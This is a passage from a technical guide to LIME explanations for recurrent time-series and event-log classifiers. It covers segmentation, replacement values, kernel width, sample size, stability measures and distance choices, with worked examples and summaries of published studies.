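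They also recommend dividing a segment's score by its length before ranking individual readings. Suppose a segment of 40 readings scores 0.20 and one of 5 readings scores 0.10. Copying each segment's score to its readings ranks those in the long segment first. Dividing gives 0.005 and 0.02 per reading, which reverses the order. The correction improved results most where segment lengths were very uneven and had practically no effect on segments of equal length.

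The study used SHAP, the general method that TimeSHAP adapts to sequences, and none of its four classifiers was recurrent. Two used hand-designed features, one was a random forest and one was the convolutional network. With LIME on an LSTM, the segments are also chosen beforehand, so a segmentation that takes more computation is still justified only if it improves the explanations. Dividing each segment's score by its length also makes sense when ranking readings, although LIME's coefficients, unlike SHAP's scores, don't add up to a fixed total. The near-tie between segmentation methods is less certain to carry over, since the traffic results for the LSTM showed large differences between them.

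Skandali (2026) directly tested the effect of the number of segments in a master's thesis, *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*. Skandali ran LIMESegment with different numbers of change points, the boundaries between segments, and measured how much the class probability changed when the readings in the top segment were put in reverse order. In the table, the number of change points is in brackets, and a higher score is better.

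| Dataset | Fewest | | | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown (pedestrian counts) | 0.258 (2) | 0.305 (5) | 0.371 (7) | 0.004 (15) |
| Coffee (spectra) | 0.204 (3) | 0.072 (5) | 0.040 (7) | 0.001 (15) |
| ECG200 (heartbeats) | 0.312 (2) | 0.191 (4) | 0.027 (8) | 0.016 (10) |
| GunPointMaleVersusFemale (hand movements) | 0.025 (3) | 0.017 (6) | 0.010 (8) | 0.001 (10) |
| Strawberry (spectra) | 0.151 (5) | 0.251 (7) | 0.295 (10) | 0.233 (15) |

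Part of the decline comes from the test itself, because more change points mean shorter segments, and reversing a short segment alters less of the input. A Chinatown series has only 24 readings, so with 15 change points the average segment has one and a half, and reversing a segment of one reading changes nothing. But this can't explain why the scores for Chinatown and Strawberry rose at first. In one example from Strawberry and another from the hand movements, changing the number of change points also gave a top segment that shared no readings with the earlier one.

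A second experiment avoids the problem of segment size. Skandali varied the window length of TSHAP, a SHAP method with sliding windows, and always replaced the top 10% of readings. The best window tested was 2 readings long for the hand movements, 5 for heartbeats, 29 for coffee and 47 for strawberry. No single length or fraction of the series would have suited all four.

### A rule for choosing

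Natural divisions in the data, such as words, account events, heartbeats or machine cycles, make good units. For a continuous signal without any, a rule of thumb is to start with 10 to 20 equal segments across all channels. Skandali's results are the reason to then repeat the explanation with half as many and twice as many. If the same region ranks highest each time, one can keep the coarsest division that shows it and split only that region further. Dynamic WindowSHAP, one of the SHAP methods Skandali reviews, automates this by repeatedly dividing the windows with high scores. Channels can be examined once the important period is known, or in a separate run with one unit per sensor.

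Units are too coarse when splitting a segment produces two parts with large attributions of opposite sign. A rise that adds 0.3 to the score and a fall that subtracts 0.3 can give their shared segment an attribution near zero, so a few segments with attributions near zero are worth splitting too. Units may also be too coarse if a top-ranked segment is long enough to contain several things an expert would name separately. Shifting all the boundaries by half a segment is a quick way to check whether one of them cuts through a pattern.

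If the units are too fine, switching off the top-ranked one barely changes the classifier's score, while switching off a group of its neighbours changes it a lot. The attributions may be small and similar everywhere, or alternate between positive and negative along a smooth stretch of signal. Their ranking may also change when LIME is rerun with another random seed. More perturbed copies can stabilise the ranking, but neighbours belong in the same unit if switching them off together has a much larger effect than switching them off one by one.

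## Choosing what stands in for a unit that is switched off

After choosing the units, the analyst must choose what the classifier receives in place of each unit that LIME switches off. For example, if a classifier multiplies each reading x_t by a weight w_t and adds up the results, LIME's coefficient for step t is w_t · (x_t − r_t), where r_t is the replacement. If the reading is a patient's temperature of 38.5 °C and the replacement is 37 °C, the coefficient measures the effect of 1.5 degrees of fever. With a replacement of zero, it measures the effect of all 38.5 degrees, although no patient has a temperature of 0 °C. With a replacement of 38.5 °C, the coefficient is zero even if the classifier relies heavily on temperature.

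An attribution therefore compares a unit with its replacement, and the replacement is part of the question the analyst is asking.

### The usual replacements

| Replacement | What the attribution measures | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the effect of having the unit at all | later steps move up |
| Placeholder token | this word against a marker | the classifier may not know the marker |
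| Zeros | the reading against zero | zero may be an extreme value |
| Segment mean | the shape of the segment | it misses the effect of the level |
| Mean of the training data | the departure from the average | jumps at the segment's ends |
| Random noise | the reading against random values | scores vary from copy to copy |
| Values from another sequence | this stretch against a real one | the result depends on the donor |
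| Generated values | the unit against what usually stands there | the generator may restore what LIME removed |

Most work on time series replaces a switched-off unit with zeros, according to Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023) in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*. The meaning of a zero depends on how the data are scaled. Meng and colleagues rescaled each channel from −1 to 1, which puts zero halfway between the lowest and highest values. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, subtracted each variable's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so their zero is an average reading. On data scaled from 0 to 1, zero is the lowest reading in the training set, and a run of zeros simulates an extreme event.

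Replacing a segment with its mean removes its shape but keeps its level. If a classifier responds to the average height of a wave, this replacement leaves that height unchanged, so the wave gets an attribution near zero. Using the mean of the training data instead removes both level and shape. A straight line between the segment's end points, which Schlegel and colleagues list as an option, avoids jumps but keeps any overall rise or fall.

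When the units are words, a placeholder that appeared in the training data, such as the token for rare words, has a learned meaning. In film reviews, that token may stand mostly for actors' names. A placeholder that never appeared in training still has its random initial vector.

Events mix numbers with categories, so an "average event" might be 60% login and 40% transaction, which no account contains. Deleting an event can also make the next record wrong if each event records the time since the one before. Suppose a login comes five minutes after an enrollment, and a transaction comes two minutes after the login. If the login is deleted, the transaction still records a gap of two minutes, when it should be seven.

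Values from another sequence are real readings, but if that sequence belongs to the same class, they may contain the same evidence. *IMFACT* (2026) takes its replacements from a donor, the most similar training series of a different class. It splits the series into components by frequency and swaps in the donor's components one at a time until the predicted class changes. This method searches for a counterfactual and doesn't use a surrogate, but LIME could use the same kind of donor to explain why the classifier chose one class over another.

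### Deleting and zeroing in a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, a step that contains only zeros is still a step. The network updates its state there, and the update can weaken what it remembers. Consider a network with a single number as its hidden state:

h_t = tanh(0.9·h_(t−1) + x_t), with h_0 = 0

The class probability is σ(4h − 2), where h is the final state and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The input has two steps, with values 1 and 0.5.

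| What the network reads | Final state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 (the original) | 0.829 | 0.789 |
| 1, 0 (step 2 zeroed) | 0.595 | 0.594 |
| 1 (step 2 deleted) | 0.762 | 0.740 |
| 0.5 (step 1 deleted) | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| nothing | 0 | 0.119 |

Zeroing step 2 lowers the probability by 0.195, while deleting it lowers the probability by only 0.049. The state after step 1 is 0.762. If step 2 is deleted, the network classifies from that state, but if it is zeroed, the network first multiplies the state by 0.9 and applies tanh again, which lowers it to 0.595. Most of the 0.195 therefore comes from the memory of step 1 decaying for one more step. If the average reading is 0.5, the same as the reading at step 2, replacing step 2 with the mean changes nothing. The measured effect of step 2 can therefore be 0.195, 0.049 or 0, depending on what replaces it.

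The choice also affects the attribution of step 1, even though zeroing that step gives the same result as deleting it in this network, where the state starts at zero and there is no bias. With equal weight on all four masks, zeroing instead of deleting lowers LIME's coefficient for step 1 from 0.474 to 0.401 and raises the coefficient for step 2 from 0.196 to 0.269.

The size of this effect depends on the network. An LSTM whose forget gate stays near one when the input is zero loses little memory, so zeroing a step and deleting it may give nearly the same prediction. In a network that forgets quickly, a long run of zeros near the end of the sequence can erase the memory of everything before it.

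### Padding and shifted positions

Many classifiers accept only sequences of a fixed length, so the software fills the gap after a deletion with padding. In the example, deleting step 2 and padding at the end gives 1, 0, the same sequence as zeroing step 2. Padding at the front gives 0, 1, and the probability is 0.740, as with a true deletion. An analyst who tries to delete steps may therefore be zeroing them without knowing it.

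Deleting step 1 and padding at the end gives 0.5, 0. The reading from step 2 is now one step further from the end, and the probability falls from 0.462 to 0.395. LIME would attribute this drop to step 1, although it comes from moving step 2. Front padding keeps the steps after a deleted one at their original distance from the end, but it moves the steps before it closer to the end. In a network that reads in both directions, padding on either side can matter.

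Some classifiers skip padding. In Keras, a Masking layer makes the recurrent layers after it ignore any step in which every value equals a chosen number, often zero. If that number is zero, zeroing a whole step has the same effect as deleting it, but zeroing only one of its channels does not. Adding a few replacement steps to the end of an intact sequence is a quick way to test whether they are neutral. Three zeros at the end of the example lower its probability from 0.789 to 0.433, so they are not neutral in that network.

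### Inputs the classifier has never seen

Any of these replacements can produce an input unlike the data the classifier was trained on. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* gives the example of interest rates for loans of different lengths, where added noise can produce a combination that is mathematically impossible given the earlier values. In a recurrent network, one such step also distorts every later hidden state. Someone can also deliberately make LIME's explanations misleading by building a classifier that behaves differently on unrealistic inputs.

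Meng and colleagues tested the problem on LSTM classifiers. They randomly replaced 20% or 50% of the readings in each test series, repeated this 50 times, and measured how often the LSTM still chose the right class. Overall, accuracy was higher when the new values came from a generative model than when they were zeros or noise. The exception was a set of insect recordings in which about 57% of the values were missing. The researchers had filled those gaps with zeros before training, so zeros were normal inputs for that classifier.

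This result fits the off-distribution explanation, but high accuracy after replacement can mean that the copies are realistic or that they still contain the evidence. A generator that guessed every missing reading correctly would keep the accuracy at its original level and make every attribution zero.

### Attempts at realistic replacement

LIMESegment, by Sivill and Flach, fills a switched-off segment with the series' own background. It breaks the series into frequencies over time, finds one that persists throughout, and rebuilds the segment from that frequency. They report better results than earlier versions of LIME on a variety of classification tasks. However, LIMESegment also changes the segmentation and the distance measure, so the background method may account for only part of the improvement. If the evidence for a class is a persistent rhythm, such as the hum of a worn bearing, the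 replacement leaves it in place, and the explanation can miss it.

Solís-Martín and colleagues compared five replacements on a convolutional network that predicts how long an aircraft engine will last from 20 series of 160 steps each. They computed LIME explanations for 256 samples and scored them on several tests. Selectivity measures how much the prediction error grows as the top-ranked readings are removed. Stability measures whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Identity measures how often the same input gets the same explanation twice. Higher scores are better on all three.

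| Replacement | Selectivity | Stability | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (the variable's average) | 0.835 | 0.554 | 1.000 |
| One (one standard deviation above it) | 0.728 | 0.349 | 1.000 |
| Normal noise | 0.582 | 0.131 | 0.008 |
| Segment mean | 0.573 | 0.130 | 0.004 |
| Uniform noise | 0.560 | 0.109 | 0.012 |

The average value did best on all three, although it is not the most realistic replacement. But the selectivity test removes readings, and if it does so by setting them to zero, as in the paper's example, it may favour explanations made with zeros. The fall in identity score from 1.000 to 0.004 is also odd. A segment's mean is the same every time, just as zero is, so the replacement alone can't explain the fall, and something else in the set-up probably differed. The comparison used a convolutional regression model and one dataset, so it supports the variable's average as a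 sensible first choice, but not as the best one for recurrent classifiers in general.

The most ambitious approach is to generate the replacement values with a model. Meng and colleagues trained a transformer to fill in masked stretches of a series from the readings around them, then ran LIME on their LSTMs with either zeros or these generated values. For each explanation, they counted how many of the top-ranked readings they had to replace before the predicted class changed. Generated values did better, requiring fewer replacements, on 11 of 20 datasets, and zeros did better on the other nine. The result was nearly a tie even though the test replaced readings using the same generator, which should favour generated values. LIME also took longer with generated values on every dataset, up to about twice as long. In a side comparison, generators that filled gaps more accurately did not noticeably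 improve the explanations.

The case for generated values is stronger when the goal is the same explanation on every run. Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2024), in *SEGAL time series classification*, argue that off-distribution copies contribute to LIME's instability. They explained each prediction 20 times and measured the overlap between the top 1% of readings, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. For LSTMs, the overlap rose from 0.58 with ordinary LIME to 0.92 with SEGAL on sign-language gestures, and from 0.67 to 0.92 on spoken vowels, but fell from 0.55 to 0.47 on aircraft hand signals. SEGAL also keeps more of each input switched on and tunes how it weights the copies. Tuning the kernel width of ordinary LIME alone raised the overlap to 0.72 on the gestures and 0.80 on the vowels, so the generator accounts for at most part of the gain.

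Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models*, object that generators give the analyst little control over what changes. They instead alter a random interval in one of four simple ways:

- Warping stretches or compresses the interval in time, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times its length.
- Scaling multiplies its values by a factor in the same range.
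- Noise adds random values with a standard deviation of 1% to 9% of the series' range.
- Slicing keeps only the interval and moves it to the start.

The method makes 500 altered copies and records which ones change the predicted class. It doesn't fit a linear surrogate, but treats a step as important if many of the intervals that changed the class cover it. On recordings of a hand drawing a gun or pointing a finger, warping identified steps 40 to 60 as important, when the hand leaves its resting position. This shows that the speed of the movement matters there, which zeroing can't show.

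Nguyen and colleagues checked whether altering the top-ranked steps changed the predicted class more often than altering the lowest-ranked ones. It did in 21 of 23 combinations of dataset, classifier and alteration, though some of the differences were small. They used only two datasets and three classifiers, none of them recurrent. They acknowledge that scaling can push values outside their possible range. Warping makes the series longer or shorter, which a recurrent classifier can handle, but it also moves every later step, so part of the effect may come from that shift.

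### Why realistic copies can still mislead

More realistic replacements do not always make explanations more stable, and the clearest evidence of this comes from images. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) compared ordinary LIME, which fills a hidden region with its average colour, with two versions that use an inpainting model to fill it with plausible content. They explained each of 100 photographs ten times and measured how well the rankings of the top ten regions agreed, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, the version with a newer inpainting model 0.852, and the version with an older one 0.723.

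The newer model produced far more realistic pictures. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, it scored 6.7, while average colours scored 30.5. The older model scored 56.5, so generated content is not always more realistic than plain patches of colour. The newer model also did better on a test of whether the explanation picks out a compact region that the classifier can recognize. Realism therefore helped locate the evidence, but it did not make the results more repeatable.

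Lindl and colleagues suggest a reason that applies equally to sequences. Ordinary LIME always fills a given region with the same colour, whereas the filler from a generator depends on what else is missing. The filler for step 5 may change when step 4 is also off, which adds variation that a linear surrogate can't capture. SEGAL's results don't contradict this, because SEGAL also changed the sampling and weighting.

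A generator can also restore what LIME removed. In one photograph, the newer model redrew three rose hips from traces left at the edge of the hidden area. Widening the hidden area removed them, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. A generator for event logs could do the same. If staff always check a loan's documents before validating it, the generator will replace a hidden document check with another one. The check then gets an attribution near zero even if the classifier depends on it.

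The opposite error is possible too. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, which averages 0.5 and is 1 in this recording, and the classifier's score is the first sensor's reading. If LIME replaces each sensor with its average and weights all four masks equally, the coefficients are 0.5 for the first sensor and 0 for the second, which is correct. But a good generator can restore either sensor from the other, so the score stays at 1 unless both are off, when it falls to 0.5. Both sensors then get a coefficient of 0.25, which gives half the credit to a sensor the classifier never uses.

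Defenders of generated values can answer that the average creates an impossible recording here, with one sensor at 1 and its twin at 0.5. But generated values show which parts of the input carry information that the rest doesn't supply. Simple replacements are usually better for finding out which parts the classifier relies on, provided that the copies aren't so strange that the scores become meaningless.

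### A practical choice

For sensor readings, the mean of each channel in the training data is a good starting point. It takes little compute, is the same in every run, and makes the attribution easy to explain. For text, a placeholder from the classifier's vocabulary keeps the other words in position. Deletion suits event logs if the classifier accepts sequences of any length and the question is whether the mere occurrence of an event affected the prediction.

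The analyst should then score the sequence with every unit off. If a fraud classifier assigns 0.95 to a log containing only fillers, the filler itself looks like fraud, and the attributions will be hard to interpret.

Repeating the explanation with a second replacement and the same masks is also worthwhile. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) similarly scores explanations under three kinds of alteration. A unit that ranks high with both replacements is a safer finding than one that ranks high with only one. If a segment matters when the training mean replaces it but not when its own mean does, the classifier is probably using the segment's level rather than its shape. When a generator supplies the replacement, the analyst should compare the new values with the originals, because a low attribution means little where the two are nearly the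 same.

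## Setting the kernel width and the number of samples

The kernel width controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as LIME switches off more of its units, and the number of samples is the number of copies. Making more copies gives more similar results across repeated runs, while changing the width changes the values those results converge to.

### The three-event log at different widths

In the three-event log, the login adds 0.2 to the fraud score, while the enrollment and the transaction together add 0.5, but only when both are present. The table shows how their coefficients change with the kernel width when each of the eight masks appears once. The last column is for a second invented classifier, which adds the 0.5 if either the enrollment or the transaction is present.

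| Kernel width ν | Enrollment, transaction (each) | Login | Enrollment, transaction (each) if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.385 | 0.204 | 0.115 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.189 |
| unlimited | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.250 |

With an unlimited kernel width, all eight masks count equally. Removing the enrollment lowers the prediction by 0.5 only when the transaction is kept, which happens in half the masks, so the average drop is 0.25. As the width shrinks, the copies that lack two or three events lose their weight first. The fit then depends on the intact log and the three copies that lack one event each, and each event's coefficient approaches the effect of removing that event alone.

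All of these values are correct, so the choice of width depends on what the analyst wants to know. A narrow width shows whether the account would still look stolen without the password change. An analyst who wants to find all the evidence of fraud, including evidence that other events duplicate, needs a wide one. In the last column, a narrow width gives both events zero, although together they supply most of the score.

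At unlimited width, the enrollment and the transaction each get a coefficient of 0.25 for either classifier, so one explanation can't show whether the classifier requires both events or whether either is enough. Comparing explanations at different widths can show this. If a unit's coefficient grows as the width shrinks, its effect probably depends on other units. If the coefficient falls towards zero, other units probably provide the same evidence.

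Changing the kernel width can even change a coefficient's sign. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document and found it negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. An interaction between features can cause this. Suppose an event lowers the score by 0.1 when a second event is present and raises it by 0.3 when the second is absent. The first event's coefficient is −0.1 with a very narrow width and +0.1, the average of the two effects, with an unlimited width.

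Measuring the effect of removing each event alone doesn't require LIME. For a log of 139 events, 140 calls to the classifier give these effects exactly, with one call for the intact log and one for each removal. LIME with a very narrow kernel width estimates them poorly because so few of its sampled copies of the log lack exactly one event.

### What the theory covers

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the first mathematical study of LIME's coefficients, covers tabular data. It proves that, for a linear classifier and with enough perturbed copies of the input, each coefficient is proportional to the gradient, the rate at which the classifier's score changes with that feature. A feature that the classifier ignores therefore gets a coefficient of about zero.

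However, the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel width. In one test, the classifier was 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that it didn't use. At a width of 1, LIME gave the two real features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared but the first did not.

This happens because LIME's table explainer records only whether a value stays in the same quarter of the training data. For a linear classifier, a feature's coefficient depends on the difference between its weighted average inside that quarter and its weighted average outside. Changing the width shifts both averages, and at one width they can be equal, which makes the coefficient zero. Garreau and von Luxburg measured distance between the values themselves, whereas the software measures it between masks by default,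 so 0.53 is specific to their setup. With masks and a fixed replacement, the surrogate can match a linear classifier exactly, so its coefficients are the same at every width.

For text, Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as the number of copies grows, the coefficients converge to a vector that depends only on the classifier, the document and the settings. This vector is linear in the classifier, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. If a system averages the probabilities of five LSTMs, its explanation is the average of their explanations. With two classes, whose probabilities add up to one, the attributions for one class are the negatives of those for the other. Neither rule holds if the analyst switches from probabilities to log-odds partway through, because the conversion isn't linear.

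For a long document and a large width, Lopardo and colleagues write the limit as

β_j ≈ 3·E[f | unit j kept] − (3/d)·Σ_k E[f | unit k kept]

where d is the number of units and E is an average over the random masks. A unit's coefficient is three times the gap between the average score of copies that keep it and the same average for a typical unit.

Suppose the enrollment and the transaction are part of a very long log. LIME's sampler makes every number of removals equally likely, so a copy that keeps the enrollment has probably lost fewer events than most. Such a copy also keeps the transaction two-thirds of the time, and having both events adds 0.333 to its score on average. Copies that keep a particular unrelated event contain both the enrollment and the transaction half the time, which adds 0.25 on average. Three times the difference between these two averages is 0.25, which matches the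 last row of the table.

Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem also gives a number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy, but this number is too large to be useful for planning. It contains the factor e^(10/ν²), which at the default width is e^160, or about 3 × 10^69, and the ninth power of the number of units, which for 139 events is about 2 × 10^19. The guarantee doesn't mean LIME needs that many copies. In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments on a review of 35 distinct words, the coefficients from 100 runs with the default 5,000 copies clustered closely around the predicted values.

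They worked out explicit coefficients for small decision trees and linear models, both using word frequencies as input. Lopardo and colleagues did the same for a classifier with a single attention layer. None of these papers gives a formula for calculating a recurrent network's explanation from its weights. The basic argument for convergence still applies, because it requires only a bounded score that depends on the mask. If the network and the replacement are both deterministic, enough copies will therefore produce a fixed explanation, and the rule about sums will hold.

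### Three reasons why explanations vary

Knab and colleagues use "instability" for several effects, including variation between repeated runs and after minor changes to the input. An analyst needs to distinguish these effects because they have different remedies.

The first source of variation is the random choice of masks. Rerunning LIME with only the random seed changed measures this variation. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masked copies, so halving it takes four times as many copies. Fixing the seed makes the output reproducible but not more accurate.

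The explanation also depends on the settings, and drawing more copies doesn't change that. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a random forest on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region a different set of three features determined the label. They ran LIME 100 times on one input from each region. It mostly picked the features that divided the regions, even where others determined the label. When they sampled copies around one of these inputs with a tenth of the original spread, LIME found the three features that determined its label. Like a narrower kernel, a smaller sampling spread concentrates the fit on inputs close to the one being explained.

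In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) describe a similar failure that would remain even with exact computation. Their example classifier uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is zero or negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input with a negative feature 6, features 3 and 4 have no effect. LIME can still credit them, because some altered copies make feature 6 positive. With masks, a very narrow width would remove this false credit, since switching off feature 3 alone changes nothing. But Amoukou and Brunel note that the width is hard to tune, especially with many features. In 2020, Garreau and von Luxburg described finding a well-founded rule for choosing it as an open problem.

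The third source is the input. Two sensor recordings that differ by less than the instrument's error should usually get similar explanations. One can test this by adding noise of that size to a recording and reusing the same masks, so that any change in the explanation comes from the input. The classifier's scores also need checking, because if the score jumps from 0.8 to 0.3, a different explanation may accurately reflect an unstable classifier.

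*ABLE*, a LIME alternative for tabular data by Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), combines the first and third sources in its definition of stability. It uses small, targeted alterations to find pairs of points just on either side of the boundary between two classes, then fits a linear model to these pairs. Khadka and colleagues compared it with LIME and several variants on six datasets and three kinds of neural network, and it ranked best on stability in 12 of the 18 combinations. None of the networks was recurrent, and ABLE identifies the features that would change the decision rather than those that produced the score.

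### Finding a sufficient number of copies

Since the theory gives no usable number, the analyst has to find one by experiment. Two measurements are enough.

One is the average rank correlation between runs. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, define consistency as

C = 2 / (R(R − 1)) · Σ ρ(run a, run b)

where R is the number of runs, the sum covers every pair of runs, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between their attributions. It equals 1 if all runs rank the units in the same order and is near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

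The other measurement is the overlap of the top K units, or Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If two lists of five share four units, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Both measurements are useful because a long log may contain a hundred events with almost no influence, and the mostly random order of these events lowers the rank correlation even when the important events are always the same.

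A practical procedure is as follows:

1. Start with 1,000 copies, or at least ten per unit if that is more, and have LIME fit all the units rather than select a few.
2. Run LIME ten times with different seeds and the same settings, and compute the average rank correlation and the average top-five overlap over the 45 pairs of runs.
3. Double the number of copies and repeat until neither figure rises by more than about 0.02.
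4. Average the coefficients of the last ten runs and report their standard deviations.
5. Repeat the explanation at half and twice the kernel width.

The thresholds are rules of thumb. The last set of runs is still useful, because averaging ten runs gives roughly the accuracy of one run with ten times as many copies. The LSTM that needed 20 seconds to score 5,000 film reviews would take a little over three minutes for ten runs of that size.

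When there are few units, lists can overlap substantially by chance. With ten units, two randomly chosen lists of five have an average overlap of 0.35. Ties also make the order unstable. The enrollment and the transaction have the same true coefficient, so using more copies will not settle which comes first. If two units keep swapping places while their coefficients stay close, the analyst should report them as equally important.

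The remedy that takes the least computation is often to use fewer units. Telnoff and colleagues explained an image classifier for scanned documents using between 100 and 8,000 copies. Consistency rose with the number of copies and fell with the number of units. It averaged 0.975 with a plain grid of 16 cells, 0.933 with regions drawn around the printed text, and only 0.432 with a standard algorithm for dividing photographs into regions. The methods also differed in how well their regions fitted the documents, so the number of units doesn't account for the whole gap. But when the researchers combined the text regions with increasingly fine grids, consistency fell steadily, from 0.875 with a single background cell to 0.615 with 300.

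### A stability test on an LSTM

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, tested stability on a recurrent classifier. Their LSTM predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 24 hourly records of 25 measurements. They treated each measurement at each hour as a separate feature, 600 in all. They ran ordinary LIME 20 times on each of two patients' records, with 1,000 copies per run, and then repeated this with S-LIME, their own version, which could use up to 100,000 copies per run. The table gives the average overlap of the top features.

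| Features compared | LIME, record 1 | S-LIME, record 1 | LIME, record 2 | S-LIME, record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| top 2 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| top 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| top 4 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| top 5 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

In the first row, two runs of ordinary LIME agreed on the most important feature only about a third of the time. For the top five, an overlap of 0.25 means that the runs shared two features. There was therefore little reason to believe the result of a single run.

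S-LIME chooses the number of copies automatically. It adds features to the surrogate one at a time, each time taking the one most strongly correlated with the part of the score not yet accounted for. Before accepting a feature, it tests whether the same one would probably win again on a fresh set of copies. If the result is too uncertain, it increases the number of copies from n to

n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

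and starts again. Z_p measures how clearly the best candidate beat the second best, and Z_α is the required margin, 1.645 for a 5% risk of error. If 1,000 copies give a margin of only 0.8, S-LIME needs about 4,200. Because two equally important features would keep it running forever, the user sets a maximum.

The sepsis results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the test and how much from having up to a hundred times as many copies, because Zhou and colleagues didn't report ordinary LIME with 100,000 copies. With 1,000 copies for 600 features, instability is hardly surprising. S-LIME makes the explanation repeatable, but the explanation can still describe the network poorly, since, as Zhou and colleagues warned, a linear model with a few features may not suit a recurrent network.

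In the 2024 experiments of Meng and colleagues with LSTMs, tuning the kernel width was enough to make ordinary LIME more repeatable. But widening the kernel also changes what the coefficients measure, so repeatability alone is a poor reason for choosing a width.

### Making better use of each copy

A narrow kernel gives most copies almost no weight. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, identified this as the main cause of instability in image explanations. They considered a kernel with Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, and masks that keep or remove each region with equal probability. For an image of 20 regions, a copy that lacks one region has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy that lacks half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty, which is meant to be a small correction, then dominates the fit and pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

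The risk is much lower with the text explainer, because its cosine distance leaves distant copies with far more weight. For a long sequence, its 5,000 copies have an effective sample size of about 3,300, calculated as (Σπ)²/Σπ², where π is each copy's weight. At a width of 0.05, the effective sample size falls to about 800. At a width of 0.01, the ridge penalty would shrink the coefficients of a 139-event log by about a third.

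GLIME addresses this by drawing nearby masks more often and weighting all masks equally, whereas LIME draws masks at random and then gives distant ones less weight. Both methods converge to the same coefficients. To apply this to the text explainer, one would choose the number of units to remove with probability proportional to the kernel weight. The gain would be modest at the default width but could be large at narrow widths.

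Tan and colleagues tested the idea on 100 photographs. At a width of 0.25, the top-20 overlap of ordinary LIME was about 0.4 even after more than 2,000 copies, while their version, GLIME-Binomial, was stable with 200 to 400 copies. But according to their formula, GLIME-Binomial at this width removes a given region about once in nine million draws. If the experiment followed the formula, nearly all of its copies were intact photographs, and the rankings agreed without containing any information about the classifier. The results at a width of 1 are more convincing, because GLIME-Binomial then removes each region 27% of the time, according to the formula, and it still needed fewer copies than LIME.

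The claim that GLIME converges "exponentially faster" is based on upper bounds on how many copies each method needs, not on the actual numbers needed. At a width of 0.25, even GLIME's bound contains a factor of e^64.

*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) instead reduces the variation by adding prior knowledge. Its Bayesian regression combines a value expected beforehand for each coefficient with the value estimated from the copies. The expected value has less weight when there are more copies, and it can come from another explanation method, for example. Zhao and colleagues report more consistent explanations over repeated runs and less sensitivity to the kernel settings. But a strong enough prior makes all runs agree whatever the classifier does. Analysts should therefore repeat the explanation with a weaker prior and check whether the important units stay the same.

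### Distances between series

All the distances so far compare masks, so switching off a flat stretch of signal counts as much as switching off a sharp peak. One can instead compare the altered series with the original, reading by reading. A copy that the replacement hardly changed then stays close to the original and keeps a high weight.

Comparing series reading by reading works badly when a pattern moves in time. In the series 0, 0, 1, 0, moving the peak one step earlier gives 0, 1, 0, 0, which is a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the original. Removing the peak gives 0, 0, 0, 0, which is a distance of 1, so the copy without the peak counts as more similar to the original than the copy that still has it.

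Dynamic time warping corrects this by letting one series stretch or pause to line up with the other. It fills in a table in which D(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i readings of one series to the first j readings of the other:

D(i, j) = |x_i − y_j| + min(D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1))

The last cell holds the distance between the two series. In the example, the moved peak aligns exactly with the original, so the distance is 0, while the copy without a peak is still at a distance of 1.

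Dynamic time warping's tolerance of timing shifts helps only if timing doesn't matter to the recurrent classifier. If the network responds to how recently a peak occurred, dynamic time warping treats as identical two inputs that the network scores very differently. It makes little difference when LIME replaces segments in place, because nothing moves. It is most useful for copies that stretch, compress or delete part of the series. For event logs, the corresponding measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two logs. If LIME only deletes events, this is the number of events removed, which the mask already records.

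Dynamic time warping is also slow. Comparing two series of 1,000 steps means filling a table of a million cells, and LIME does this for every perturbed copy. Limiting how far the alignment can shift reduces the number of cells to fill.

Any new distance needs a new kernel width, since the text explainer's default suits only cosine distance. A simple method is to set ν to 0.85 times the median distance between the copies and the original. A copy at the median distance then has a weight of 0.50, the same weight that a copy missing half its units gets under the default text settings.

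## Explaining classifiers that depend on order and distant steps

The surrogate fits better with the right kernel width and enough copies, but it is still a sum with one term per unit, and LIME never reorders the units it keeps. Both limits matter when a classifier responds to how steps are arranged, as recurrent classifiers often do.

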